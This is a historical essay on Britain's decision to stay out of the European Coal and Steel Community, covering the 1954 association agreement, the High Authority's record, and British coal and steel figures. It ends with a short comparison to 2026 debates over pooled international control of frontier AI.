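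But the Six also had doubts about supranational authority. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1950) reported on 7 July that the Belgians had misgivings about the exact nature of the Authority, while the French kept repeating that the supranational principle was central. The Council of Ministers was one result of such doubts, but it gave no government a veto over decisions that the treaty left to a majority. A later document from PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, noted that this set it apart from other international bodies.

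If Britain had joined the talks, the Belgians and the Dutch would have had a powerful ally and might have won more control for ministers. Britain would have been less likely to obtain a national veto. France and Germany had agreed to go ahead without Britain, which limited what it could gain by threatening to leave. Edelman had written that the plan would almost certainly fail if the Labour government did not try to make it succeed, but the Six completed it in ten months. Monnet's fear would therefore have been reasonable if Britain had joined with the principle still open, as ministers proposed, but probably exaggerated if it had joined on Dutch terms, because the French could then have held Britain to the principle it had accepted.

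On those terms, Britain could have left at any time before ratification, but not freely afterwards. By the spring of 1951, ministers would probably have had to choose between accepting a fifty-year treaty without a national veto and withdrawing late, as Attlee had warned against doing. They would at least have known by then what powers the High Authority would have, which they had said in June 1950 they needed to know.

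## What did association give Britain instead of membership?

British ministers stayed out of the Paris talks, but by mid-July 1950 they and their officials had agreed to look for a way of associating Britain with whatever organisation the Six created. Association would let Britain consult with the new body without having a vote in it or a duty to obey it. Churchill later used the phrase "with, but not of" to sum up the same attitude to a planned European army.

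According to William Blyton, a Labour MP and former Durham miner, the Attlee government helped the Six to finish their treaty (Hansard, 1955). Allied controls over German industry were an obstacle to a Franco-German agreement, and Britain said it would accept whatever the two countries decided. Blyton recalled that Britain had offered to coordinate investment, prices and markets with the Community, and even to seek an agreement on wages.

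### Why the Conservatives did not apply to join

Churchill became prime minister again in October 1951, six months after the Six had signed the Treaty of Paris. In opposition he had seemed a great champion of European unity, and Macmillan and Maxwell Fyfe, now both ministers, had shared his enthusiasm. But within weeks Eden, the new Foreign Secretary, ruled out any direct British role in supranational institutions (Young, 1985, *Churchill's 'No' to Europe*). Maxwell Fyfe had to disappoint the Consultative Assembly in Strasbourg. Its president, the Belgian politician Paul-Henri Spaak, resigned and attacked the British government from the floor.

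Macmillan tried to change the policy from inside the government. At the end of February 1952 he put a paper to the Cabinet that discussed a currency link between Britain and Europe, but on 13 March the Cabinet approved Eden's approach. Macmillan wrote in his memoirs that British policy had been almost a betrayal, and Robert Boothby, another Conservative delegate to Strasbourg, wrote that Britain had betrayed Europe. Young thinks the evidence supports a very different account.

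The Conservative motion of June 1950 gives some support to Young's view. It asked the government to join talks on a treaty that nobody had yet written. By October 1951 there was little left to negotiate. Britain would have had to accept a fifty-year treaty with no national veto, terms the Macmillan–Eccles plan had tried to avoid, or ask the Six to reopen it while their parliaments were ratifying it. A Conservative could therefore vote to attend the talks in 1950 and oppose joining the Community in 1951 without contradicting himself.

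Some Conservatives had promised more than the motion did. In February 1955, Blyton told the Commons that Boothby had said in May 1951 that the party would accept the supranational authority. Anthony Nutting, the Minister of State for Foreign Affairs, replied that no spokesman of the present government had accepted supranational control of basic industry while in opposition. Hugh Dalton pointed out that Blyton was referring to speeches in Strasbourg, which the British press might not have reported as fully. Boothby held no office in 1955, so Blyton and Nutting could both have been right, but listeners in Strasbourg could hardly have known which Conservatives to believe.

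Duncan Sandys, who negotiated the association agreement for Britain, said in the same debate that both parties had agreed in 1950 that full membership was out of the question. His account simplified the 1950 debate, in which Eden had been willing to discuss a binding authority if it came with safeguards, but it accurately described Conservative policy in office.

### Eden's plan and the delegation of 1952

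Eden hoped to connect the Community with the rest of Western Europe through the Council of Europe, to which Britain already belonged. *Aide-mémoire by the Government of the United Kingdom* (1952) presented his idea to the Council's members. The Council's Committee of Ministers and Assembly would keep their existing work but also become institutions of the Schuman Plan and of the European Defence Community, the planned common army of the Six. British ministers and members of parliament would then have sat close to the bodies that supervised the High Authority, without Britain joining the Community.

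Eden reported in the UK Cabinet paper *Future of the Council of Europe* (June 1952) that the other governments had received his proposals well, but the lasting result was smaller. Nutting told the Commons in 1955 that members of the Community's Assembly and the Consultative Assembly now held joint meetings, where British delegates could discuss coal and steel, but only the Community's own Assembly could dismiss the High Authority.

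On 1 September 1952, less than six weeks after the treaty took effect, Britain opened a delegation at the High Authority's seat in Luxembourg. Its head, Sir Cecil Weir, had wide experience of British industry. C. G. Lancaster, a Conservative who visited Luxembourg, praised the delegation's grasp of its problems. The High Authority's staff impressed visitors from both parties. Frederick Mulley, a Labour member from Sheffield, had expected the High Authority to be remote and rigid, but came to see it as a practical body that consulted governments and trade unions at every stage.

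### Monnet's offer and the British reply

Monnet, by then President of the High Authority, wrote to the British government on 24 December 1953 to propose a formal association. He wanted the two sides to reduce or remove protection between their coal and steel markets and accept common rules for their trade policies. Eden told the Commons in January that the government had received the proposal "with great interest", according to Hansard (1954).

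Monnet had proposed that the association begin with obligations, but the government then decided that it was too early to settle what policies the association should follow. Sandys told Monnet that Britain preferred a more modest step, a permanent arrangement for consultation that might develop with experience.

George Chetwynd, the Labour member for Stockton-on-Tees, told the Commons that the British steel industry was not very enthusiastic about the agreement and would rather have made a commercial arrangement directly with firms on the continent. According to another Labour member, G. R. Mitchison, the Iron and Steel Federation, the employers' body, disliked written codes and wanted to bind itself as little as possible. Chetwynd thought a commercial arrangement could be a disaster, and both he and Blyton preferred an agreement between governments. Chetwynd wanted to prevent a return of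 the interwar cartels, while Blyton remembered how competition for export markets had forced miners' wages down.

Aubrey Jones, a Conservative with connections to the steel industry, gave the fullest argument against removing all barriers. Britain had introduced its steel tariff in the 1930s, when foreign competition threatened an industry important to national security, and Jones argued that it might need the tariff again. Britain also restricted exports of coal and steel because both were scarce, and he thought free exports would endanger full employment. He also argued that free trade would eventually force Britain to adopt the Community's pricing policies. He concluded that Britain would become very largely a full member and would have to advance towards political union with the continent.

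The last step of this argument was too strong. The European Free Trade Association, which Britain founded with six other countries in 1960, abolished industrial tariffs between its members without any political union. But Jones was right that free trade in coal and steel would have limited how a British government could control exports and set prices.

An agreement to discuss prices did not force the National Coal Board to change them. The Board charged more for coal abroad than at home, a practice known as dual pricing, which Blyton said brought in a good yearly revenue. The Community had abolished dual pricing among its members and strongly opposed it. If Britain had accepted common trade rules, the Board might have lost this income, and Blyton feared that it would then use its weaker accounts to resist wage claims.

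Throughout the negotiations, Sandys consulted the Coal Board and the Iron and Steel Board, the public body that supervised the steel industry. Their chairmen, Sir Hubert Houldsworth and Sir Archibald Forbes, signed the agreement with him in London on 21 December 1954. Monnet and two colleagues signed for the High Authority, and each of the Six signed separately. René Massigli, still ambassador in London as he had been in May 1950, signed for France.

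### What the agreement required

The full text of the agreement appears in the UK Government's *Agreement concerning the relations between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1956). Article 1 set up a Council of Association between the British government and the High Authority. Article 2 allowed each side to send up to four people. In letters exchanged on the day of signature, Sandys and Monnet agreed that the British representatives would include a minister whenever possible, one member of the Coal Board and one of the Iron and Steel Board. The High Authority would normally send at least three of its own members.

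Articles 3 to 5 set out the Council of Association's procedures. The Council would have two joint secretaries, could appoint committees, and would meet alternately in Luxembourg and London. Its papers and proceedings would stay confidential unless it agreed to publish them.

Article 6 committed both sides to a continuous exchange of information and to consultation on matters of common interest. It listed ten such subjects:

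- conditions of trade between Britain and the Community
- supplies of coal and steel
- supplies of raw materials
- pricing arrangements, including subsidies
- market and price trends
- general aims of development and the main lines of investment policy
- trends in production, consumption, exports and imports
- the effects of other sources of energy
- technical developments and research
- the safety, health and welfare of workers

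The article excluded wages and other questions that employers and employees normally negotiated. By Blyton's account, the list otherwise covered most of what Labour had offered to discuss in 1950 and 1951.

In an emergency, Article 7 applied. If Britain, the High Authority or one of the Six was considering new trade restrictions because of a slump or a shortage, it had to bring the matter to the Council of Association before imposing them, or immediately after imposing them if there was no time. For example, if demand for steel fell and France wanted to limit imports of British plate, a French representative could join the meeting and the British side could suggest another solution. If they failed to agree, France could still impose the limit, subject to its other international obligations. It could not have limited imports of German plate in this way, because the Treaty of Paris forbade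 such restrictions between members. Britain was equally free to restrict trade after consulting, as Sandys was careful to tell the Commons.

Under Article 8, either side could ask the Council of Association to examine tariffs, quotas, subsidies and other barriers to trade. The Council would then try to propose reductions that both sides could accept. Sandys stressed that Britain had made no commitment to lower its steel tariff.

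The High Authority was less free in these tariff talks than the British were. In a protocol signed three days before the agreement, it promised the Community's Council of Ministers not to develop proposals under Article 8 during the treaty's transitional period without the Council's unanimous instructions. Any one of the Six could therefore block an offer to Britain. In these talks, the High Authority lacked the power to act without governments' consent that British ministers had objected to in 1950.

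Article 9 required the Council of Association to consider consumers, other countries and Britain's special relationship with the Commonwealth. Article 10 allowed a British minister to meet the Community's Council of Ministers to discuss subjects of common interest, and Britain or any of the Six could call such a meeting. Article 11 required a published annual report.

The agreement committed Britain only to continued talks, but for nearly half a century. It was to last as long as the Treaty of Paris, until 2002, and like the treaty it had no provision for withdrawal.

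### What the agreement left out

Britain had no vote in any Community institution, and the High Authority gained no power over British firms. The Council of Association did not decide by majority vote. When Major Legge-Bourke asked what would happen if its members divided four against four, Nutting answered that both sides kept full freedom of action and could take decisions only by complete agreement. The agreement also provided no court or arbitrator for disputes.

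Trade unions had no seats. Blyton objected because prices, markets and safety all affected the men in the two industries. Nutting replied that the British members formed a government delegation, so the Iron and Steel Federation had no seat either, and he promised that ministers would consult the unions. Workers in the Community were represented more formally, on a committee that advised the High Authority.

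Blyton also wanted British MPs to have a voice in the Community's Assembly. Nutting said Britain could not very well ask for this, and referred him to the joint meetings in Strasbourg.

The British Parliament had less control in practice than in theory. Ministers remained responsible for every decision their delegation took, so association met the demand that Attlee and Cripps had made in 1950. But Legge-Bourke feared that the confidentiality rule would let a minister refuse to tell the Commons about coal and steel policy because the Council of Association had not agreed to publish its papers. When the Conservative Peter Roberts asked whether ministers might decline to answer questions about the Council's work, Nutting said he would want to see the question first.

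The House approved the agreement without a vote. Jack Jones, the Labour member for Rotherham, said the Conservatives had put into print what Labour had put into words. But Harry Hynd, the Labour member for Accrington, regretted that Britain had not joined at the beginning. Other speakers had called the British approach "empirical", which Hynd said was a respectable name for "a rather selfish attitude".

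### The Council of Association at work

The agreement took effect on 23 September 1955, when West Germany deposited the last ratification. The Council of Association first met in Luxembourg on 17 November. René Mayer, a former French prime minister who had succeeded Monnet, presided, and Peter Thorneycroft, the President of the Board of Trade, led the British delegation. In his opening speech, printed in CVCE's *First meeting of the ECSC-United Kingdom Association Council* (1955), Mayer said he hoped the review of trade barriers would increase trade. The meeting adopted rules of procedure and set up three standing committees, for trade relations, steel and coal, according to Hansard (1955).

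Association produced results slowly. Hansard (1955) records that when the government was asked in December 1955 what agreements the two sides had concluded, it replied that no question of making any had yet arisen. Two years later, the Council proposed limits on iron and steel tariffs under Article 8, which was its main concrete achievement. Britain, the Six and the High Authority accepted these proposals in a treaty of 25 November 1957, which took effect on 22 October 1958.

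The UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1959) gives the maximum duties for each product. The Six agreed to limit what they charged on British steel, and Britain agreed to limit what it charged on theirs. Some of the limits for ordinary steel were:

| Product | West Germany | Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | France | Italy | Britain (whichever was greater) |
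|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingots | 3% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 10% or £3 5s. a ton |
| Hot-rolled plate, 3 mm or thicker | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 10% or £4 15s. a ton |
| New rails | 6% | 6% | 7% | 10% | 10% or £4 5s. a ton |

Britain kept the right to charge higher import duties than most of the Six. If steel plate cost £40 a ton, for example, France could charge at most £2 8s. on a ton from Britain. Britain could charge a French producer 10% of the price or a fixed £4 15s. a ton, whichever was higher. Ten per cent of £40 would be £4, so the fixed sum would apply, which is nearly 12% of the price. The percentage would exceed the fixed sum only if plate cost more than £47 10s. a ton.

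The tariff agreement went beyond consultation by setting limits on each side's duties, but the obligation was fairly weak. A government that wanted to exceed the limits had to consult the others in the Council of Association. If they did not agree, it could still impose the higher duty thirty days after giving notice. Any signatory could also end the agreement with six months' notice. British steel exporters gained some protection against sudden increases, though they still paid duties in the Community that their competitors inside it did not.

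### What each side gained

Association was valuable to Britain mainly as what Nutting called an "observation post". British officials could learn what the High Authority was planning and object before it acted. Lancaster, the Conservative who had praised the British delegation, hoped that early warning would soften the effects of a slump, when the Community might compete harder in Britain's traditional markets. Britain kept control of its coal and steel, and the government could ignore any advice it disliked.

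But the Community could ignore British advice as well. By 1955 the Six produced more than twice as much steel as Britain and slightly more coal, so their decisions on tariffs and prices mattered to British exporters. As a member, Luxembourg could vote on some of these decisions, while Britain could only ask for a meeting. Information was useful to Britain mainly when the Six had their own reasons to compromise. In a June 1960 answer, the government described the Council of Association only as "useful for discussion" and said Britain would consider membership only as part of a wider European settlement (Hansard, 1960).

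The High Authority gained recognition from Britain, Western Europe's largest coal and steel producer. Its members sat opposite British ministers, and it asked that its London delegation have the same diplomatic privileges as the British one in Luxembourg. This request divided the Conservatives. Aubrey Jones thought Britain should grant it, even if Britain did not wish to join, because the High Authority was the beginning of a European government. Legge-Bourke replied that such a body had neither sovereignty nor a right to exist.

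Association also meant that Britain could not weaken the High Authority's powers from outside, as Monnet had feared in 1950 that it would do from inside. Monnet obtained much less free trade than he had asked for, but he does not seem to have regarded the agreement as final. Mitchison recalled him saying that the British would not bind themselves much at first, but would come closer if the thing worked.

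Alfred Robens, who spoke first for Labour in the 1955 debate, called the association agreement a model for Britain's relations with any later European community, and Nutting agreed. Mulley wanted the government to warn the Six that it could not attend any future conference that required it to accept a supranational principle first. Later that year the Six began talks on a common market for all goods. Britain had given up very little for the association agreement, which probably encouraged ministers to expect that they could again stay out and arrange suitable terms afterwards.

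Britain did not join the Coal and Steel Community until 1973, when it also joined the European Economic Community, as Green (2021) points out in *The real origin of the European Union ‘supranationalist’ state*. Membership replaced the association agreement nearly thirty years before it was due to expire. Britain gained access to the Community's reserve funds of about £90 million and agreed to contribute £24 million in three annual instalments. It could keep controlling exports of certain grades of scrap to the other members for only two more years.

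## Did the High Authority do what Britain feared, and what did staying out cost?

The High Authority no longer existed when Britain joined the Community in 1973. In 1967 the Six had merged it with the executives of the European Economic Community (EEC) and Euratom, the nuclear energy organisation, into a single Commission that took over its powers. But the High Authority had governed coal and steel for fifteen years, long enough to test what British ministers had predicted in 1950.

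### The Belgian pits

Cripps had warned of a body that could put a whole coalfield out of production. The treaty gave the High Authority no such general power, but it made a partial exception for Belgium, where coal was hard to mine and wages were high. Delville (1951), in *The Belgian coal industry and the Schuman Plan*, described the arrangement from a Belgian coal executive's point of view. Belgian coal would stay outside the common market for a five-year transition period, while subsidies from Belgium and levies on other countries' mines helped to lower its price. During that time the High Authority could make the Belgian government cut output by up to 3% a year, or more if economic conditions changed. Delville reckoned that 3% came to 900,000 tonnes, the output of two or three medium-sized pits.

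The High Authority seems to have relied mostly on persuasion. According to TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits*, it urged the Belgians to modernise their mines and close the marginal ones, and they largely ignored it. At the end of the 1950s, the postwar coal shortage turned into a glut. Oil and cheap American coal took over much of the market, and even the Ruhr's efficient mines could not sell all their coal, as CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) describes.

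In February 1959 Belgium's own coal board decided to close eight of the 13 mines in the Borinage, a poor district near the French border. Miners went on strike and barricaded the roads. In Quaregnon, 20,000 strikers and sympathisers filled the square under banners reading "Death to the Coal and Steel Community!" The prime minister, Gaston Eyskens, said that Belgium could no longer decide its own coal policy and had to adapt, according to TIME's *Belgium the Black Country*.

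Eyskens was partly right. Belgium could not lawfully keep out cheaper Ruhr coal after the transition, and it needed the High Authority's permission to subsidise its mines. But a Belgian body had chosen which pits to close, and earlier Belgian governments had put off the decision out of fear. Labour ministers had feared that a government would have to answer for closures it could not prevent. In the Borinage, a government used the Community to defend closures that its own coal board had ordered, which must have made it harder for miners to know whom to blame.

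### The vote of May 1959

That spring the High Authority asked the Council of Ministers to let it declare a "manifest crisis" in coal. Under the treaty it could then have set production quotas for individual firms and restricted imports from outside the Community. Belgium wanted it to have these powers, because quotas would have forced more efficient mines elsewhere to share the cuts. The French thought quotas would export unemployment to France.

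On 14 May, the ministers of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the plan and those of France, West Germany and Italy voted against it, according to Laybourn's report for *Le Monde*, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). The French minister, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, said that a supranational authority had no business restricting the output of individual firms. British ministers had argued much the same in 1950, when France asked them to accept the High Authority in principle. Charles de Gaulle had since returned to power in France, and his government was hostile to supranational control.

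Delville predicted in 1951 that ministers would never agree to quotas, because each would vote in his own country's interest. He was right about the result in 1959, though he had expected France to side with Belgium and the Dutch to oppose it.

The plan failed because both of the Community's large coal producers voted against it. Laybourn pointed out that the High Authority would have won if only one of them had done so. If Britain had been a member, with the same voting rule and the other six votes unchanged, it could have joined the three Benelux countries to form a majority of four out of seven that included a large producer. Britain would therefore have had the deciding vote on whether the High Authority could use one of its strongest powers.

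After the vote, the Council approved help for Belgium. The High Authority would raise its spending on unemployment benefits for Belgian miners from $2 million to $5 million and pay part of the labour costs of closures under the Belgian government's own schemes. Two weeks later, a Community working party proposed closing ten more Belgian mines that year and cutting the Borinage's pits from 14 to five within three years. *ECSC further reduces Belgian coal production* (Gobbi, 1959), an article in the Italian Communist newspaper *L'Unità*, presented the proposal as a blow that would mainly benefit German monopolies. Community officials did help to plan closures, but they did not impose the programme on the Belgian government, which had asked for help with it.

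Pit closures hurt miners badly in either case. The number of underground workers in Belgium fell by a third between January 1958 and September 1960, according to High Authority figures that the Marxist writer Tony Cliff (1961) took from a Belgian newspaper. Alan Milward nevertheless thought that European integration had eased the social consequences of the closures, according to the European Parliament's summary of his book *The European Rescue of the Nation State*.

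### When the Community did overrule governments

Governments often kept uneconomic steel plants open despite the Community's rules. The French government supported uncompetitive firms with subsidies and cheap loans, and controlled steel prices in breach of the treaty. Italy kept its exemptions after the transition period had ended. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, conclude that the Community was "mainly a paper tiger". When the High Authority found in 1954 that most firms were disregarding its rules on published prices, it allowed them to deviate from those prices by 2.5%. French and Italian steelmakers challenged even this in the Court of Justice and won.

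But the Community had some power. West Germany paid its miners a bonus, which gave its mines an advantage over those of other members. The Dutch coal producers challenged it, and in 1961 the Court ruled that it was an illegal subsidy. Germany repealed it in 1964 after years of pressure from the High Authority. A British government that wanted to raise miners' pay from public funds might have met the same objection, so the Treasury's worry in 1950 about interference with wages had some basis.

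The High Authority also acted when the Six could not agree on how far to protect their steel industries from cheap imports. In the winter of 1963–64 it used its own powers to recommend a minimum tariff of 9%. Such recommendations bound governments to the aim but let them choose the means. The French government deplored this supranational method. Britain had no vote on the minimum, which was higher than any tariff that France, West Germany or the Benelux countries had agreed in 1957 to charge on British ingots, plate or rails.

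Ministers finally allowed quotas when demand for steel collapsed in the 1970s and early 1980s. The Commission imposed them on about 80% of production, and by the time it declared the crisis over in 1988, restructuring had eliminated more than 152,000 jobs, according to European Sources Online. This was closer to what Cripps had feared than anything the High Authority did. But national governments agreed to the quotas, after spending heavily on rescues of their own that failed. Alter and Steinberg say one reason they agreed was that politicians could blame unelected officials for the pain.

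The High Authority's record therefore gives little support to the prediction that a supranational body would close British pits against a minister's wishes. But the fear was not unreasonable in June 1950. The High Authority asked for extensive powers over production in 1959, and a council of ministers, which Schuman's declaration had not mentioned, blocked the request.

### British pits under national control

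Britain had 901 pits at the end of 1950, 698 at the end of 1960 and 292 in 1970–71, according to official figures in Hansard. Annual output fell by about a third over the same two decades, from 205.6 million to 135.5 million tonnes. The drop in the number of pits overstates the closures, because the Coal Board also merged collieries, which the closure figures exclude (Hansard 1991). Even so, the Board closed 419 collieries between nationalisation in 1947 and the end of 1962 (Hansard 1963), and another 286 in the seven years to June 1970 (Hansard 1973).

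The collieries employed an average of 693,000 people in 1950 (Hansard (1967)). Official figures for 1973 are 252,000 in Hansard (2004) and 268,000 in Hansard's *Coal Industry*. By either figure, more than 60% of the jobs had gone before a European authority had any power over British coal.

The Board closed pits under both Labour and Conservative governments. Its highest twelve-month total, 63, came in the year to June 1968, under Harold Wilson's Labour government. Closures had slowed to 16 in Labour's last twelve months, and they became rarer still after the Conservatives won the election of June 1970, with 29 in the next three and a half years.

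These figures show that public ownership and a responsible minister did not save the pits from cheap oil, but not whether British miners would have fared better or worse inside the Community. From 1958 to 1960, Belgium lost a third of its underground workers, while British colliery employment fell by about 13%. The gap cannot be attributed to the Community, because the two measures differ slightly and Belgium had some of the least efficient mines in the Six. Pits also varied greatly in size, and British and Belgian ministers had different means of helping their mines.

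The argument over accountability was about who should decide, so the number of closures cannot settle it either. A miner who lost his job in 1968 could at least vote against the government that had allowed it, although this did not reopen the pit.

### Steel output and trade

Steel output grew much more slowly in Britain than in the Community's three largest producers. The following figures from Hansard (1979), in millions of tonnes, compare 1952, when the treaty took effect, with 1972, the last year before Britain joined.

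| Country | Crude steel, 1952 | Crude steel, 1972 | Steel exports, 1952 | Steel exports, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16.7 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| West Germany | 15.8 | 43.7 | 1.8 | 13.8 |
| France | 10.9 | 24.1 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Italy | 3.6 | 19.8 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| United States | 84.5 | 120.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Japan | 7.0 | 96.9 | 1.6 | 20.9 |

In 1952 Britain made more steel than West Germany and exported slightly more. Twenty years later it made little more than half as much as West Germany and exported less than a third as much. The 1952 German figures seem to leave out the Saar, but this explains only a few million tonnes of the increase in German output. The Six together made about three times as much steel as Britain in 1960 and nearly four times as much in 1970, according to national figures in Hansard (1977).

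The Community does not account for this whole gap. World steel output rose by 80% between 1960 and 1970, while that of the Six rose by 49% and Britain's by 13%. Japan had the fastest growth of the countries in the table and belonged to no comparable organisation. American output grew even more slowly than British output between 1952 and 1972, despite an enormous home market.

Smaller European countries provide a better comparison. According to Hansard (1971), steel output grew from 1958 to 1970 by an average of 7.1% a year in Sweden, 6.5% in Switzerland, 6.0% in Denmark and 3.0% in Britain. All four were in the European Free Trade Association and outside the Community. By the same method, the combined output of West Germany, France and Italy grew by about 5.1% a year. The Danish and Swiss industries were tiny, so their rates mean less than Sweden's. Even so, a European country could evidently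 expand its steel industry quickly without joining the Six, and Britain's slow growth must have had other causes as well.

West Germany also had more room to grow because the Allies were holding down its output in 1950, so some of the later increase was recovery. According to annual figures in Hansard, the combined share of West Germany, France and Italy in world output rose only slightly between 1950 and 1973, from 13.3% to 13.8%. Britain's share fell from 8.7% to 3.8%.

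Exports are harder to judge because the figures include sales between members. Steel that a mill in Lorraine sold to a factory in the Ruhr counted as a French export, and free trade within the Community should have encouraged such sales. In 1958 the political scientist Ernst Haas took growing trade among the Six as evidence that a common market existed. A year later the economist William Diebold found little sign that the Community itself had changed the pattern of production or trade.

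Later research supports Diebold. According to Alter and Steinberg, the members had no tariffs or quotas in force on coal, iron ore and scrap when they formally abolished them in 1953. More important barriers, such as national subsidies and railway rates, largely survived. In 1966 a French steelworks still needed 16.4 hours of labour to make a ton of steel, compared with 12.7 in Germany and 10.0 in Italy. Stronger competition would probably have narrowed these gaps. The historian John Gillingham concluded that "the economic impact of the community was slight".

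Membership would have spared British steelmakers the Community's duties, but there is no good evidence that it would have closed much of the gap in output. Joining did not produce a revival either. British output fell from 26.6 million tonnes in 1973 to 20.4 million in 1977, though a world slump was also reducing French and German output.

### From Messina to membership in 1973

The political effects of staying out are easier to trace. In June 1955 the foreign ministers of the Six met at Messina and agreed to examine a common market for all goods. Britain sent a Board of Trade official to the talks that followed and withdrew before the end of the year. It then proposed a wider free trade area in which each country would set its own tariffs on goods from outside the area, so that Britain could keep its Commonwealth preferences. The Six went ahead without Britain, and the EEC began work in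 1958.

Supranational authority was less of an obstacle by then. The French parliament had rejected the European Defence Community in 1954, and the Six gave the EEC's Commission weaker enforcement powers. The High Authority could fine firms and withhold payments, whereas the Commission could only ask the Court to rule that a government had broken the treaty. Britain still stayed out, which suggests that its objection in 1950 had not been only to the High Authority's powers.

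Britain applied to join in 1961, and de Gaulle vetoed the application in January 1963. He blocked a second one in 1967. Talks began in earnest in 1970, after he left office, and Britain became a member on 1 January 1973. The Committee of Officials had been right in June 1950 that Britain could still join European discussions later, but Britain needed French consent for membership and waited more than eleven years after first applying.

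By 1970 Britain had little left to shape. The Six had settled a common farming policy and were agreeing one for fishing. They were also considering a monetary union, which Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, had set out in a report that year. Werner proposed permanently fixed exchange rates and full convertibility between their currencies, according to Gresham College's *Entry into the European Community, 1971-73*.

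Sir Con O'Neill, who led the British officials in the negotiations, thought that the only possible approach was to "swallow the lot, and swallow it now". LSE (2018) quotes this from his account, which was confidential until 2000. He called the whole negotiation "peripheral, accidental and secondary", because getting in was what mattered. British ministers had refused in 1950 to accept one principle before they knew the details, but two decades later Britain accepted a large body of detailed rules that it had not helped to write.

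Britain also had less to bargain with by the time it joined. Eden had expected Britain's output to earn it influence, and in 1950 the country made about a third of Western Europe's steel. In its first year of membership, it made about 18% of the nine members' steel, according to figures in Hansard (1974).

### Dell's charge and the replies

In *The Schuman Plan and the British Abdication of Leadership in Europe* (1995), Edmund Dell held the Attlee government responsible for much of this. He argued that neither domestic politics nor Britain's role in the Commonwealth and the wider world had made the refusal necessary. He thought that if Schuman could persuade the French to seek a partnership with Germany a few years after the occupation, British leaders could have persuaded their own public to join. He blamed a "lack of leadership, of imagination, of analytical and diplomatic skills" (quoted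 in Times Higher Education's *Britannia in fur coat and no knickers*, 1995).

Dell believed that Britain could have shaped the treaty with the help of other governments that disliked Monnet's ideas. By staying away, it had "entrenched Franco-German leadership in Europe", and it had never since been able to break into that partnership. In *The Schuman Plan and the British Abdication of Leadership in Europe*, his 1996 review of Dell's book, Richard Griffiths agreed with this and much else. But he denied that ministers had acted mainly out of pique or had failed to make a policy. In his view, they were following the policy of January 1949, which they had confirmed that October, and botched only the tactics. Britain was still citing the same policy when it left the talks in 1955.

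In his reply to Griffiths, Dell agreed that the tactics were bad and added that they were dishonest, because ministers pretended to consider a plan they had no intention of joining. He did not accept that an existing policy excused them from thinking again. British officials did come up with new ideas once Schuman had spoken, drafting an alternative scheme in which independent experts would run an international coal and steel authority but report to a body of government representatives. They expected the Paris talks to fail and kept the scheme for then, so it was never published. Dell thought that if Britain had proposed something like it before May 1950, the French might have found it attractive, because it would have brought Britain in. He conceded that it would have given France less security against Germany than the High Authority did, which was Griffiths's main doubt about it.

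Dell also argued that the Treaty of Paris should have been "perfectly acceptable" to Britain, since the negotiators had removed any serious danger to British interests even without Britain's help. The High Authority's later weakness supports him. But the treaty had not been written in June 1950, so his argument is a stronger criticism of the Conservatives than of Labour, because the Conservatives could read it and still did not apply.

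The same weakness also supports the view that Britain lost little by staying out. If the High Authority could not enforce its own rules, Britain would have given up little independence by joining, but it would also have gained little economically. Most of Britain's steel exports went outside Europe, and ministers had reason to think that the Commonwealth and the United States mattered more to its future. This argument is convincing for coal and steel in the early 1950s, but it does not address Dell's political argument about who would lead Europe afterwards.

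Staying out did weaken Britain's position in relation to the EEC, but not all of that harm followed from the decision of June 1950. The Six used the Treaty of Paris as a starting text when they negotiated the EEC, and a founder member of the Coal and Steel Community would have had a strong position in those talks. De Gaulle could not have vetoed Britain's entry if Britain had already been a member. But Britain took part in the 1955 talks on the common market and then withdrew. It could have made the same choice after joining the Schuman Plan, unless some years of working with a fairly harmless High Authority had changed the government's mind.

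## Which leading AI powers decline pooled control today, and who is pooling without them?

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In 2026 the American government opposed any new international body to govern AI, while China called for cooperation on safety. There is little sign that either would place its companies under a common authority. In September about twenty other states called for a global oversight body, and on 2 December seven European countries launched a joint research laboratory.

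### Research, inspection and binding control

These plans would take very different amounts of control away from governments. Suppose a company is about to train a model that could help people build biological weapons, and governments in other countries want to prevent this.

If those governments share only a research laboratory, they can study the danger and try to build safer systems, but they cannot make the company do anything. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is one such laboratory. Its member states jointly fund it and govern it through a council, and it has no authority over physicists elsewhere.

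If the governments agree to inspections, a common body can examine the company's data centres or test the model and report what it finds. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. Its board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot close a reactor. The company's own government would still decide whether the training went ahead, but would find the danger harder to hide.

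Under binding control, the common body could order the company to stop even if the company's government objected. Only this arrangement pools control in the way the Schuman Plan proposed for coal and steel. Unlike a shared laboratory, which needs no inspectors, such a body would need a way to check whether the company had obeyed.

### The American case against international oversight

Jacob Helberg, the American Under Secretary of State for economic growth, energy and the environment, argued for "innovation sovereignty" on 25 June at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg criticised governments that wanted to build and control every layer of the supply chain within their own borders. He thought the real measure of sovereignty was whether a country could contribute to future breakthroughs,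 so governments should help entrepreneurs, researchers and companies to specialise and work with trusted partners abroad.

This was mainly an argument against self-sufficiency, and it works for a country only if its partners keep supplying what it no longer makes. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave a reason to doubt that they would in December, when she said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Helberg's idea is also compatible with a common regulator, since countries can specialise and trade under shared rules.

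Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State, spoke about oversight more directly at the same summit. He said companies, rather than governments, had built the most advanced technology in the United States, and no state-directed rival could keep pace with free-market countries that worked together. He wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" in the United Nations and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed in 2025. He also said more than 20 countries supported the American approach. But who built a technology does not determine who should supervise it, since private companies also make aircraft and medicines, and governments regulate both.

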